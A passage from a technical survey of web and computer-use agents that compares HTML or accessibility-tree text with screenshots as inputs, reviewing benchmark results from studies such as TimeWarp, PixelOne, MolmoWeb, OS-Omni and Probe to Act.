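| Compressed HTML, with the nesting removed | 67% | 7,178 |
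| Compressed HTML, one of the best versions | 73% | 18,943 |

The screenshot more than doubled the input and raised the success rate by two percentage points. Schiepanski and Piël conclude that images are of little value to these models. The scores are averages over three runs, but the test used only 52 pages, so two points is about one page. A test this small could easily miss a real benefit of ten points.

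The scoring may also hide some of the screenshot's benefit. Two annotators with web development experience listed every acceptable set of elements, and an answer passed if it included one complete set, even if it also named other elements. If a page has three identical "Schedule" buttons, one for each doctor, an agent on a live site has to click one of them, and a screenshot could show which button belongs to which doctor. Under this scoring, a model with only the list of page elements could name all three buttons and still pass.

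The evidence is stronger for improving the text than for adding a screenshot. Even after light compression, the pages averaged about 24,000 tokens, so cutting the raw version off at 8,192 tokens typically removed much of the page, and GPT-4o succeeded only 38% of the time. Schiepanski and Piël's own compression method merges nested containers, drops unimportant attributes and shortens the formatting, but keeps most interactive elements as they are. With this text, success rose to as much as 73%, a gain of about 18 pages, compared with one page from adding the screenshot. The best compressed version beat the screenshot version by only about four pages, which could be chance.

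Schiepanski and Piël didn't try the compressed HTML together with a screenshot, though they suggest it as future work. The list omits ordinary text and how elements nest, so the screenshot could add some information. The compressed HTML already includes much of that information, so a screenshot might add even less to it. The screenshot would still be the only input that shows what is in photographs.

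### Text or pictures in the same model

In TimeWarp, their benchmark of changing website designs, Ishmam and Marino gave the same vision-language models either text or a picture, never both. Their results therefore measure the effect of replacing text with a picture, which is a harder test for vision than adding a picture to text.

The benchmark has 103 test goals on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Each site comes in six designs based on different periods of the web, which makes 618 tasks. Ishmam and Marino averaged three runs. The table gives the overall success rates, and those marked "about" are averages over the six designs.

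| Model | HTML | Accessibility tree | Plain screenshot | Screenshot with numbered elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | 24.3% | 23.0% | 0.6% | about 12% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B Thinking | 12.6% | 12.8% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 15.3% | 18.3% | 8.8% | about 11% |

All three models did best with text. Numbering the elements in the screenshots raised the first Qwen model's score from almost nothing to about 12% on the same pages, so much of its trouble with plain screenshots was in telling the browser where to act. But that was still only half its score with HTML, so it had other problems too. The "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, did worse than the first with both kinds of text and with numbered screenshots, and Ishmam and Marino found that it made more errors in visual reasoning. Both versions almost always failed with plain screenshots.

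How much a screenshot helps depends on the site. Tasks in the shop often require looking at product photographs, while tasks on the news site mostly involve searching and reading.

| Model | News: HTML | News: numbered screenshot | Shop: HTML | Shop: numbered screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | 33.6% | 16.4% | 20.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B Thinking | 26.5% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 27.8% | 15.4% | 10.5% | 11.7% |

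On the news site, HTML leads by 12 to 18 points. In the shop, it leads by about 6 points with one model, and the two inputs score about the same with the other two. The pictures seem to make up for much of the missing text when the task concerns appearance. An agent with both inputs might do better in the shop than the single-input agents tested here, since the text would help it operate the site and the picture would help it judge the products.

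TimeWarp also complicates WebGUM's best result for screenshots, which came from tests that changed only the HTML. TimeWarp changed both the code and the appearance. The first Qwen model's success varied by 7.4 points across the six designs when it read HTML and by 18.8 points when it used numbered screenshots. Ishmam and Marino suggest that the appearance changed more than the code did. Gemma's results varied by about 7 points with either input, so this weakness doesn't affect every model. A screenshot is a good backup when only the code changes, but after a real redesign it may be less reliable than the HTML.

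### Vision still helps agents with newer models

*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of newer models, reached a more favourable conclusion about vision. It studied agents that can call tools as well as click and type. A tool here is a function that does the work of several browser actions. A search tool might find the search box, type a query and submit it. The study used five models: GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and Mistral Large 3.1.

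The study covers two benchmarks of simulated websites. It uses 764 tasks from WebArena, whose sites include a shop, a forum and a map, and 910 tasks from VisualWebArena, whose sites are a shop, a forum and a classified ads site. Some of the VisualWebArena tasks are designed so that the agent has to look at images.

Lou and colleagues report that visual information still improves performance, both for browser-only agents and for agents with tools. Agents with tools cope better without it than browser-only agents do. This makes sense, because an agent that calls a search tool doesn't have to find the search box. But it would still need to see a product to check it against a description such as "the striped one".

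Their main experiments also show why we shouldn't measure the value of vision by comparing different agents. They tested three agent frameworks, two of which use screenshots. The table gives the success rates with GPT-5 and no tools.

| Framework | Observation | WebArena | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALT | DOM and screenshot | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| SkillWeaver | Accessibility tree and screenshot | 39.2% | 37.9% |
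| Hybrid-Agent | Accessibility tree and DOM | 36.5% | 32.0% (two of the three sites) |

On WebArena, WALT and SkillWeaver, which use screenshots, both beat Hybrid-Agent, which doesn't. But SkillWeaver leads Hybrid-Agent by only 2.7 points, while WALT leads SkillWeaver by 13.7. Some other difference between the frameworks evidently matters much more than the screenshot, perhaps the prompts or the way they describe the page.

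If screenshots explained SkillWeaver's lead over Hybrid-Agent, the lead should be much larger on VisualWebArena, which requires looking at images, than on WebArena. On the shop and the forum, which both frameworks attempted in both benchmarks, the average lead across the five models is 6.5 points on VisualWebArena and 4.5 on WebArena, a small difference in the expected direction. GPT-5 also completed about a third of the VisualWebArena tasks it attempted in Hybrid-Agent, whose listed observation doesn't include a screenshot. An agent can therefore do many tasks from text even in a benchmark designed to test vision.

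### Why the studies disagree

Only three of these experiments report scores for both a model that has the page's text and a similar model that also has a screenshot.

| Study | Models | Test | Text only | Text and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furuta and colleagues | Flan-T5, with and without an image encoder | 5,600 attempts on practice pages | 88.7% | 94.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Flan-T5, and BLIP-2 built on it | 1,339 steps on recorded pages (new tasks) | 53.5% | 47.0% |
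| Schiepanski and Piël | GPT-4o | 52 recorded pages | 63% | 65% |

One reason for the disagreement is the quality of the HTML. If the code for a search button is `<button>Search</button>`, a screenshot of the button repeats what the HTML already contains. If the code is `<button class="x7"></button>` and the page displays a magnifying glass, only the screenshot shows what the button does. WebGUM's results fit this pattern. Screenshots added 5.5 points with the original HTML and 17 to 23 points when Furuta and colleagues altered it. Better processing of the HTML also seems to reduce the need for screenshots, since HTML-T5 reads code better than WebGUM's language model and beat WebGUM without any screenshots.

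The average gain from adding screenshots depends on the choice of tasks as much as on the text. Suppose screenshots raise success from 30% to 70% on tasks that depend on appearance and make no difference to the others. A benchmark would show a gain of 2 points if 5% of its tasks depended on appearance, and 20 points if half of them did. A difference in tasks could explain why Schiepanski and Piël found so little benefit on a general sample, while Lou and colleagues, whose benchmarks include many visual tasks, found that vision still helps.

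Finally, a screenshot helps only if the model can read it. BLIP-2's encoder may have missed small details, and the Qwen models struggled with plain screenshots of pages they could partly handle as text. Models have become better at reading screens since GPT-4V, so negative results from older or smaller models may underestimate what a screenshot would add today. But newer models also read long HTML better, which leaves fewer mistakes for a screenshot to correct.

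## Can an agent do without the HTML?

An agent can now do without the HTML if its model is strong enough. In early 2024, agents that located page elements from pixels did badly on real websites. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed 92.8% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of live websites, using only screenshots. Smaller models often still do better with text. There is much less evidence on whether a strong model works better or more cheaply without the HTML.

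### What each input leaves out

A screenshot is available for any website, desktop program or phone app, and it shows what a person would see. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) uses screenshots as the main input for its benchmark, which covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Accessibility trees, by contrast, depend on the platform and the application and may be incomplete or missing. This is mainly a reason to use screenshots when comparing agents across platforms. It matters less for an agent that works only in a browser, where there is always a DOM.

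Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, give two reasons for using screenshots instead of HTML that do apply to browsers. Page code differs between sites and can change in a minor update, and people can follow an agent's behaviour more easily if it works from the same view of the page as they do.

The case for text is still that it gives exact targets and draws on what a language model has learned from reading.

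Some common page features can be read from only one of the two inputs, the screenshot or the HTML. A canvas, for example, is a blank area on which a script draws, so a theatre's seating plan might appear in the HTML as a single empty element.

| Page feature | Agent with only text | Agent with only a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Seating plan on a canvas | May find no seats at all | Can see the seats |
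| Icon button without a label | May not know what the button does | Can see the icon, but has to recognise it |
| Consent dialog over the page | May try to press buttons behind it | Can see that it covers the page |
| Very small control | Can name it exactly | May click beside it |
| Content below the visible area | Usually has it already | Has to scroll |
| Options in a closed drop-down list | Often has them already | Has to open the list |

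### CogAgent and PIX2ACT on real text

Early evidence favoured text over screenshots. PIX2ACT scored 96.2 on the small pages of MiniWoB++ but only 46.7 on WebShop, whose pages contain far more text.

Zheng and colleagues evaluated SeeAct alongside CogAgent, a vision-language model that predicts the coordinates of its target. On recorded pages from real websites, CogAgent's step success rate was 17.6% for new tasks, 13.4% for new websites and 15.5% for new subject areas. SeeAct, which picked its targets from a list of HTML elements, scored more than twice as high on each. Planning probably explains part of the gap, because CogAgent had to decide what to do as well as where to click, while SeeAct used GPT-4V for both. But GPT-4V also struggled to match its plans to numbered boxes on the screenshot, so finding the target was a serious weakness of agents that relied on screenshots in early 2024.

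### Finding small targets

Researchers can test this skill separately. They give a model a screenshot and a short instruction, such as "open the alignment menu", and check whether its click lands inside the target.

Small controls on large screens are hard for an agent that works only from screenshots. Many models shrink a big screenshot to save computation, which can blur an icon so much that it looks like the one next to it. Some also choose where to click from a fixed number of positions, so each position covers more pixels as the screen grows. PIX2ACT's grid of 32 by 32 bins was precise enough on a practice page, where each bin measured about 5 by 7 pixels. On a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels, each bin would measure 120 by 67.5 pixels, which is larger than many buttons.

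Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *PixelOne*, keep the screenshot at full size. They first train a teacher model that searches for the target by zooming in:

1. The teacher divides the screenshot into a 4 by 4 grid and keeps the two most likely cells.
2. It zooms in on both, divides each into an 8 by 8 grid, and again keeps the two best cells.
3. It repeats this once more and clicks the centre of the best cell.

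On the large screen above, the final cells would be about 15 by 8 pixels. But the search takes three passes through the language model and five through the image encoder per click. Tian and colleagues therefore train a student model that starts with the teacher's weights and learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the regions the teacher searched. The student needs only one pass. It scores every 32-by-32-pixel patch, picks the best one, and then picks a pixel inside it.

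The last choice requires some care in training. Suppose ten pixels on a button have a probability of 0.09 each, and one pixel beside the button has 0.10. The button has 90% of the probability, but the model clicks the single most likely pixel and misses. Tian and colleagues correct this with a loss for a pixel k on the button,

ℓ = log(1 + Σ e^(z_v − z_k))

where z is a pixel's score and the sum runs over the pixels v in the same patch that are off the button. In the example, the sum is 0.10 ÷ 0.09, or about 1.11, so the loss is about 0.75. If training brings it below log 2, about 0.69, every pixel off the button must score lower than pixel k, and the click lands on the button. Changing only this loss raised the larger model's accuracy by 4.1 points on ScreenSpot Pro, a test with high-resolution screenshots of professional software.

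The table compares the results with those of other models built for this job. The average includes the original ScreenSpot, where all these models scored between 86% and 93%.

| Model | ScreenSpot V2 | ScreenSpot Pro | OSWorld-G | Average of four tests | Seconds per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Swift-4B | 89.0% | 29.2% | 45.9% | 62.6% | 0.12 |
| PixelOne-Pro, 4 billion parameters | 92.9% | 68.1% | 71.2% | 80.6% | 0.32 |
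| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 94.0% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 81.3% | 1.09 |
| PixelOne-Pro, 35 billion | 94.5% | 72.0% | 76.9% | 83.8% | 0.43 |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 96.2% | 72.0% | 78.2% | 85.0% | 0.58 |

PixelOne's main contribution is speed. UI-Venus-2 is slightly more accurate on average, but it writes its coordinates as text, which takes about 11 calls to the language model per click.

GUI-Swift, which shrinks large screenshots to limit the number of visual tokens, does nearly as well as the others on ScreenSpot V2 but much worse on ScreenSpot Pro. It was also trained on only 27,500 examples, compared with 500,000 for PixelOne-Pro. But an earlier 4-billion-parameter PixelOne trained on about 21,600 targets reached 48.9% on ScreenSpot Pro, so keeping the full resolution probably explains a good part of the difference.

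The largest general-purpose models now outperform these specialists on the hardest test. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot Pro without tools, compared with 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### MolmoWeb learned from agents that read the page

MolmoWeb, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has to plan as well as click accurately, and it does both without the HTML or the accessibility tree. At each step it receives the instruction, a screenshot, its ten most recent actions, and the page's address and title. It writes a short thought and then an action, such as a click at a point on the screen.

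However, its training relied heavily on them. For the largest set of demonstrations, Gupta and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash carry out tasks on real websites by reading the accessibility tree and naming elements. They saved a screenshot at each step and converted the named elements into coordinates. Demonstrations that used the accessibility tree made up over half of the training mixture, and human demonstrations made up about a quarter. Gupta and colleagues also used the names and positions in the trees to generate more than 7 million examples of where to click for a given description.

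The structured demonstrations seem to have been better training data than human ones. In a smaller experiment, Gupta and colleagues collected 2,700 demonstrations from the tree-reading agent and 2,700 from people, on the same tasks. The model trained on the agent's demonstrations completed 53.0% of tasks on WebVoyager, compared with 35.4% for the one trained on people's. People explored more and took detours, which may have made their demonstrations harder to imitate, while the agent could read what each element was for. So a page's structure can be very useful in training even if the finished agent never sees it. PIX2ACT's image model had also learned to read web pages by predicting their HTML.

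Gupta and colleagues tested the finished model on live websites, with automatic judges. Every agent in this table had up to 100 steps.

| Agent | Observation | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree and numbered screenshot | 65.1% | 34.6% | 16.0% | 30.8% |
| Fara-7B | Screenshot | 73.5% | 34.1% | 26.2% | 38.4% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | Screenshot | 78.2% | 35.3% | 42.3% | 49.5% |
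| Gemini 3 Flash | Accessibility tree | 85.6% | 44.8% | 55.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini computer-use preview | Screenshot | 88.6% | 57.3% | 62.0% | 63.0% |

MolmoWeb beat the GPT-4o agent, which used both inputs and a much larger model, although the two were about level on Online-Mind2Web. This shows that training can make up for having less input and a smaller model, but GPT-4o was an old model by then.

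MolmoWeb trailed Gemini 3 Flash, its main teacher, by 7 to 14 points. Gupta and colleagues point out that Gemini is presumably much larger, only has to name its target, and receives the page's words as text. MolmoWeb has to read them from the screenshot, and it sometimes fails on small print and long passages. The comparison can't show how much each of these differences matters. But an agent using screenshots can evidently achieve comparable scores, since Google's computer-use model beat the tree-reading Gemini on three of the four benchmarks and nearly matched it on the fourth. The two are different Gemini models, so this isn't evidence that the screenshot was the better input.

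Gupta and colleagues estimate that with four attempts at each WebVoyager task, MolmoWeb would succeed at least once on 94.7% of them, which would eliminate about three quarters of its single-attempt failures. Trying again would not have helped much if the screenshots had lacked something essential, so most of those failures were more likely slips, such as a bad click early on. However, four attempts also give the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimate is only 60.5%, so many of its tasks seem to be beyond this model however often it tries.

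### The leading models in 2026

Companies don't always say what their agents see. These are some of the main results for web and desktop tasks, with the observation where the source gives it:

| Model | Benchmark | Observation | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Online-Mind2Web, live websites | Screenshots | 92.8% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | WebArena-Verified, simulated websites | DOM and screenshots | 67.3% | – |
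| GPT-5.4 | OSWorld-Verified, desktop | Screenshots | 75.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OS-Omni, web tasks | Screenshots | 87.5% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | OS-Omni, web tasks | Screenshots | 81.3% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OS-Omni, web tasks | Screenshots | 70.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1, desktop, partial credit | Not stated | 89.3% | – |

The first row shows a large gain over 2025, when Operator led the same benchmark with 61.3%. Judges and websites may differ between the two tests, so the exact gain is uncertain. Desktop scores have also kept rising. R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified in June.

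The Claude Fable 5.2 score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists GPT-6 Astra at 79.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5%. We can learn a good deal about the models from these scores, but little about whether an agent can do without the HTML, because we don't know what inputs the agents received.

GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on one browser benchmark without the DOM and 67.3% on another with it. The benchmarks have different tasks and scoring, so these results don't show whether the DOM helps or hurts.

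OS-Omni's web tasks are useful evidence because every model had only screenshots and the benchmark checks the final state of the software, such as the contents of a shopping cart, rather than how the screen looks. OS-Omni tasks are also long, taking people about 68 steps on average. GPT-6 Astra completed 42 of the 48 web tasks (88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 94%), so it did at least roughly as well as the people in the study, but the test is too small to show that it did better.

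Weaker models did far worse with the same input. GLM-5.3 completed 45.8% of the web tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 22.9% and Qwen 3.8 27B none. These models may have struggled with the long tasks as much as with the screenshots. Shen and colleagues list four common kinds of failure, and only one of them, clicking a neighbouring control or misreading a dense screen, is mainly about vision. Agents also failed to save their work, acted before a page had loaded or without dealing with a dialog, and lost track of copied information, which HTML wouldn't do much to prevent.

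OS-Omni can also give agents an accessibility tree, with or without the screenshot, but Shen and colleagues report results only for screenshots. Testing GPT-6 Astra on the same 48 tasks with each input would show much more about the value of the HTML than the model's current score does.

### Qwen3-VL did better with text

*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) ran that kind of comparison with a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 358 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld, including 44 in the Chrome browser. The model had two attempts at each task, with up to 15 steps in each.

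| Observation | All 358 tasks | 44 Chrome tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Accessibility tree | 15.6% | 18.2% |
| Compressed accessibility tree | 20.7% | 25.0% |

The Chrome scores correspond to only 2, 8 and 11 tasks, but text's overall lead over screenshots is too large to be due to chance. The tree lists each element's position, so the model could copy a location instead of estimating it.

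The compression step uses hand-written rules to separate pop-up dialogs from the page behind them, remove duplicates and irrelevant elements, shorten long passages, and group the remaining elements by region. Takeshita and colleagues developed these rules from 145 screens in nine kinds of application, so an unfamiliar program might need new ones.

In one of their examples, the model failed with both the screenshot and the ordinary tree on a flight-booking page where a privacy dialog covered the form. With the screenshot, it recognised the dialog but kept clicking in the wrong place. With the ordinary tree, which listed the dialog alongside everything else, it tried to use the form behind the dialog. With the compressed tree, which listed the dialog separately, it switched on the necessary options, confirmed them and carried on with the booking.

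The screenshot score seems surprisingly low. Gupta and colleagues list Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older, smaller model from the same family, at 89.3% on ScreenSpot V2, so one would expect the newer model to click the right buttons in a dialog. Perhaps the way the test asked for coordinates didn't suit the newer model. GPT-5.4's 75.0% on a later version of OSWorld shows that screenshots contain enough information for most such tasks. The result from Takeshita and colleagues is better evidence about what input to give this kind of model than about the limits of screenshots.

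### Looking at the picture when the DOM isn't enough

A developer doesn't have to choose one input for every step. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Act*, start with an agent that has the DOM and a screenshot with numbered boxes, and let it check one against the other before it acts. The agent can:

- highlight a DOM element on the screenshot to see what it looks like
- select a region of the screenshot and list the DOM elements inside it
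- draw a box around something that is visible but missing from the DOM, and give it an identifier so that it can click it
- save a note, such as a price it has verified.

Li and colleagues call the missing controls "ghost elements" and give canvas buttons and dynamic overlays as examples.

On VisualWebArena, these checks raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 54.1% to 61.2% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 42.4% to 48.7%. They also increased Flash's average time per task from 380 to 433 seconds. Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate fell from 24.6% to 18.0% when Li and colleagues only described the checks in its prompt. After training on examples of how to use the checks, the model reached 32.9%.

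Li and colleagues randomly removed 30% of the interactive elements from the DOM without changing how the pages looked. The standard agent then succeeded 16.0% of the time, and the agent with all the checks 27.1%. The ability to add missing elements accounted for about 5 points of the second agent's score, which fell to 22.3% without it. On a smaller set of tasks with the DOM intact, that ability added only 0.3 points. Ghost elements, which are visible but missing from the DOM, are probably rare on these simulated sites, but may be more common on sites that rely heavily on canvases or custom controls.

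The same study tested untrained Qwen3-VL-8B with a plain screenshot and no DOM. It succeeded 18.5% of the time, about 6 points less than with both inputs. The numbered boxes could account for some of that difference, since they also remove the need to predict coordinates. Still, this small model, at least, did worse without the DOM even on a benchmark designed to test vision.

### When pixels are the cheaper choice

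Gupta and colleagues also leave out the accessibility tree to save tokens, but how many this saves depends on how developers prepare each input. Takeshita and colleagues cut the average tree from about 8,760 tokens to 1,910, and for Chrome from about 5,540 to 1,740, while raising the success rate. At that length, the text no longer uses many more tokens than a picture.

Screenshots take more tokens if the agent has to hit small targets. PixelOne uses one visual token for each patch of 32 by 32 pixels, so a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels takes about 900 tokens, and one of 3840 by 2160 takes about 8,100. A developer can shrink the larger screenshot to save tokens, but then the small controls start to blur, and the agent may no longer be able to hit them precisely.

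Agents that read screenshots can also need more steps. Like PIX2ACT on WebShop, MolmoWeb takes three actions to search a site, with a new screenshot for each. Gupta and colleagues suggest combining these into one action, so the extra steps come from MolmoWeb's current set of actions rather than from its use of pixels, though scrolling is harder to avoid.

A desktop program with a poor accessibility tree or a website drawn on a canvas may have no usable text, which makes pixels the obvious choice. On an ordinary website, the browser has already built the DOM, so an agent can use it with little extra work when a label is too small to read or a button too small to click.
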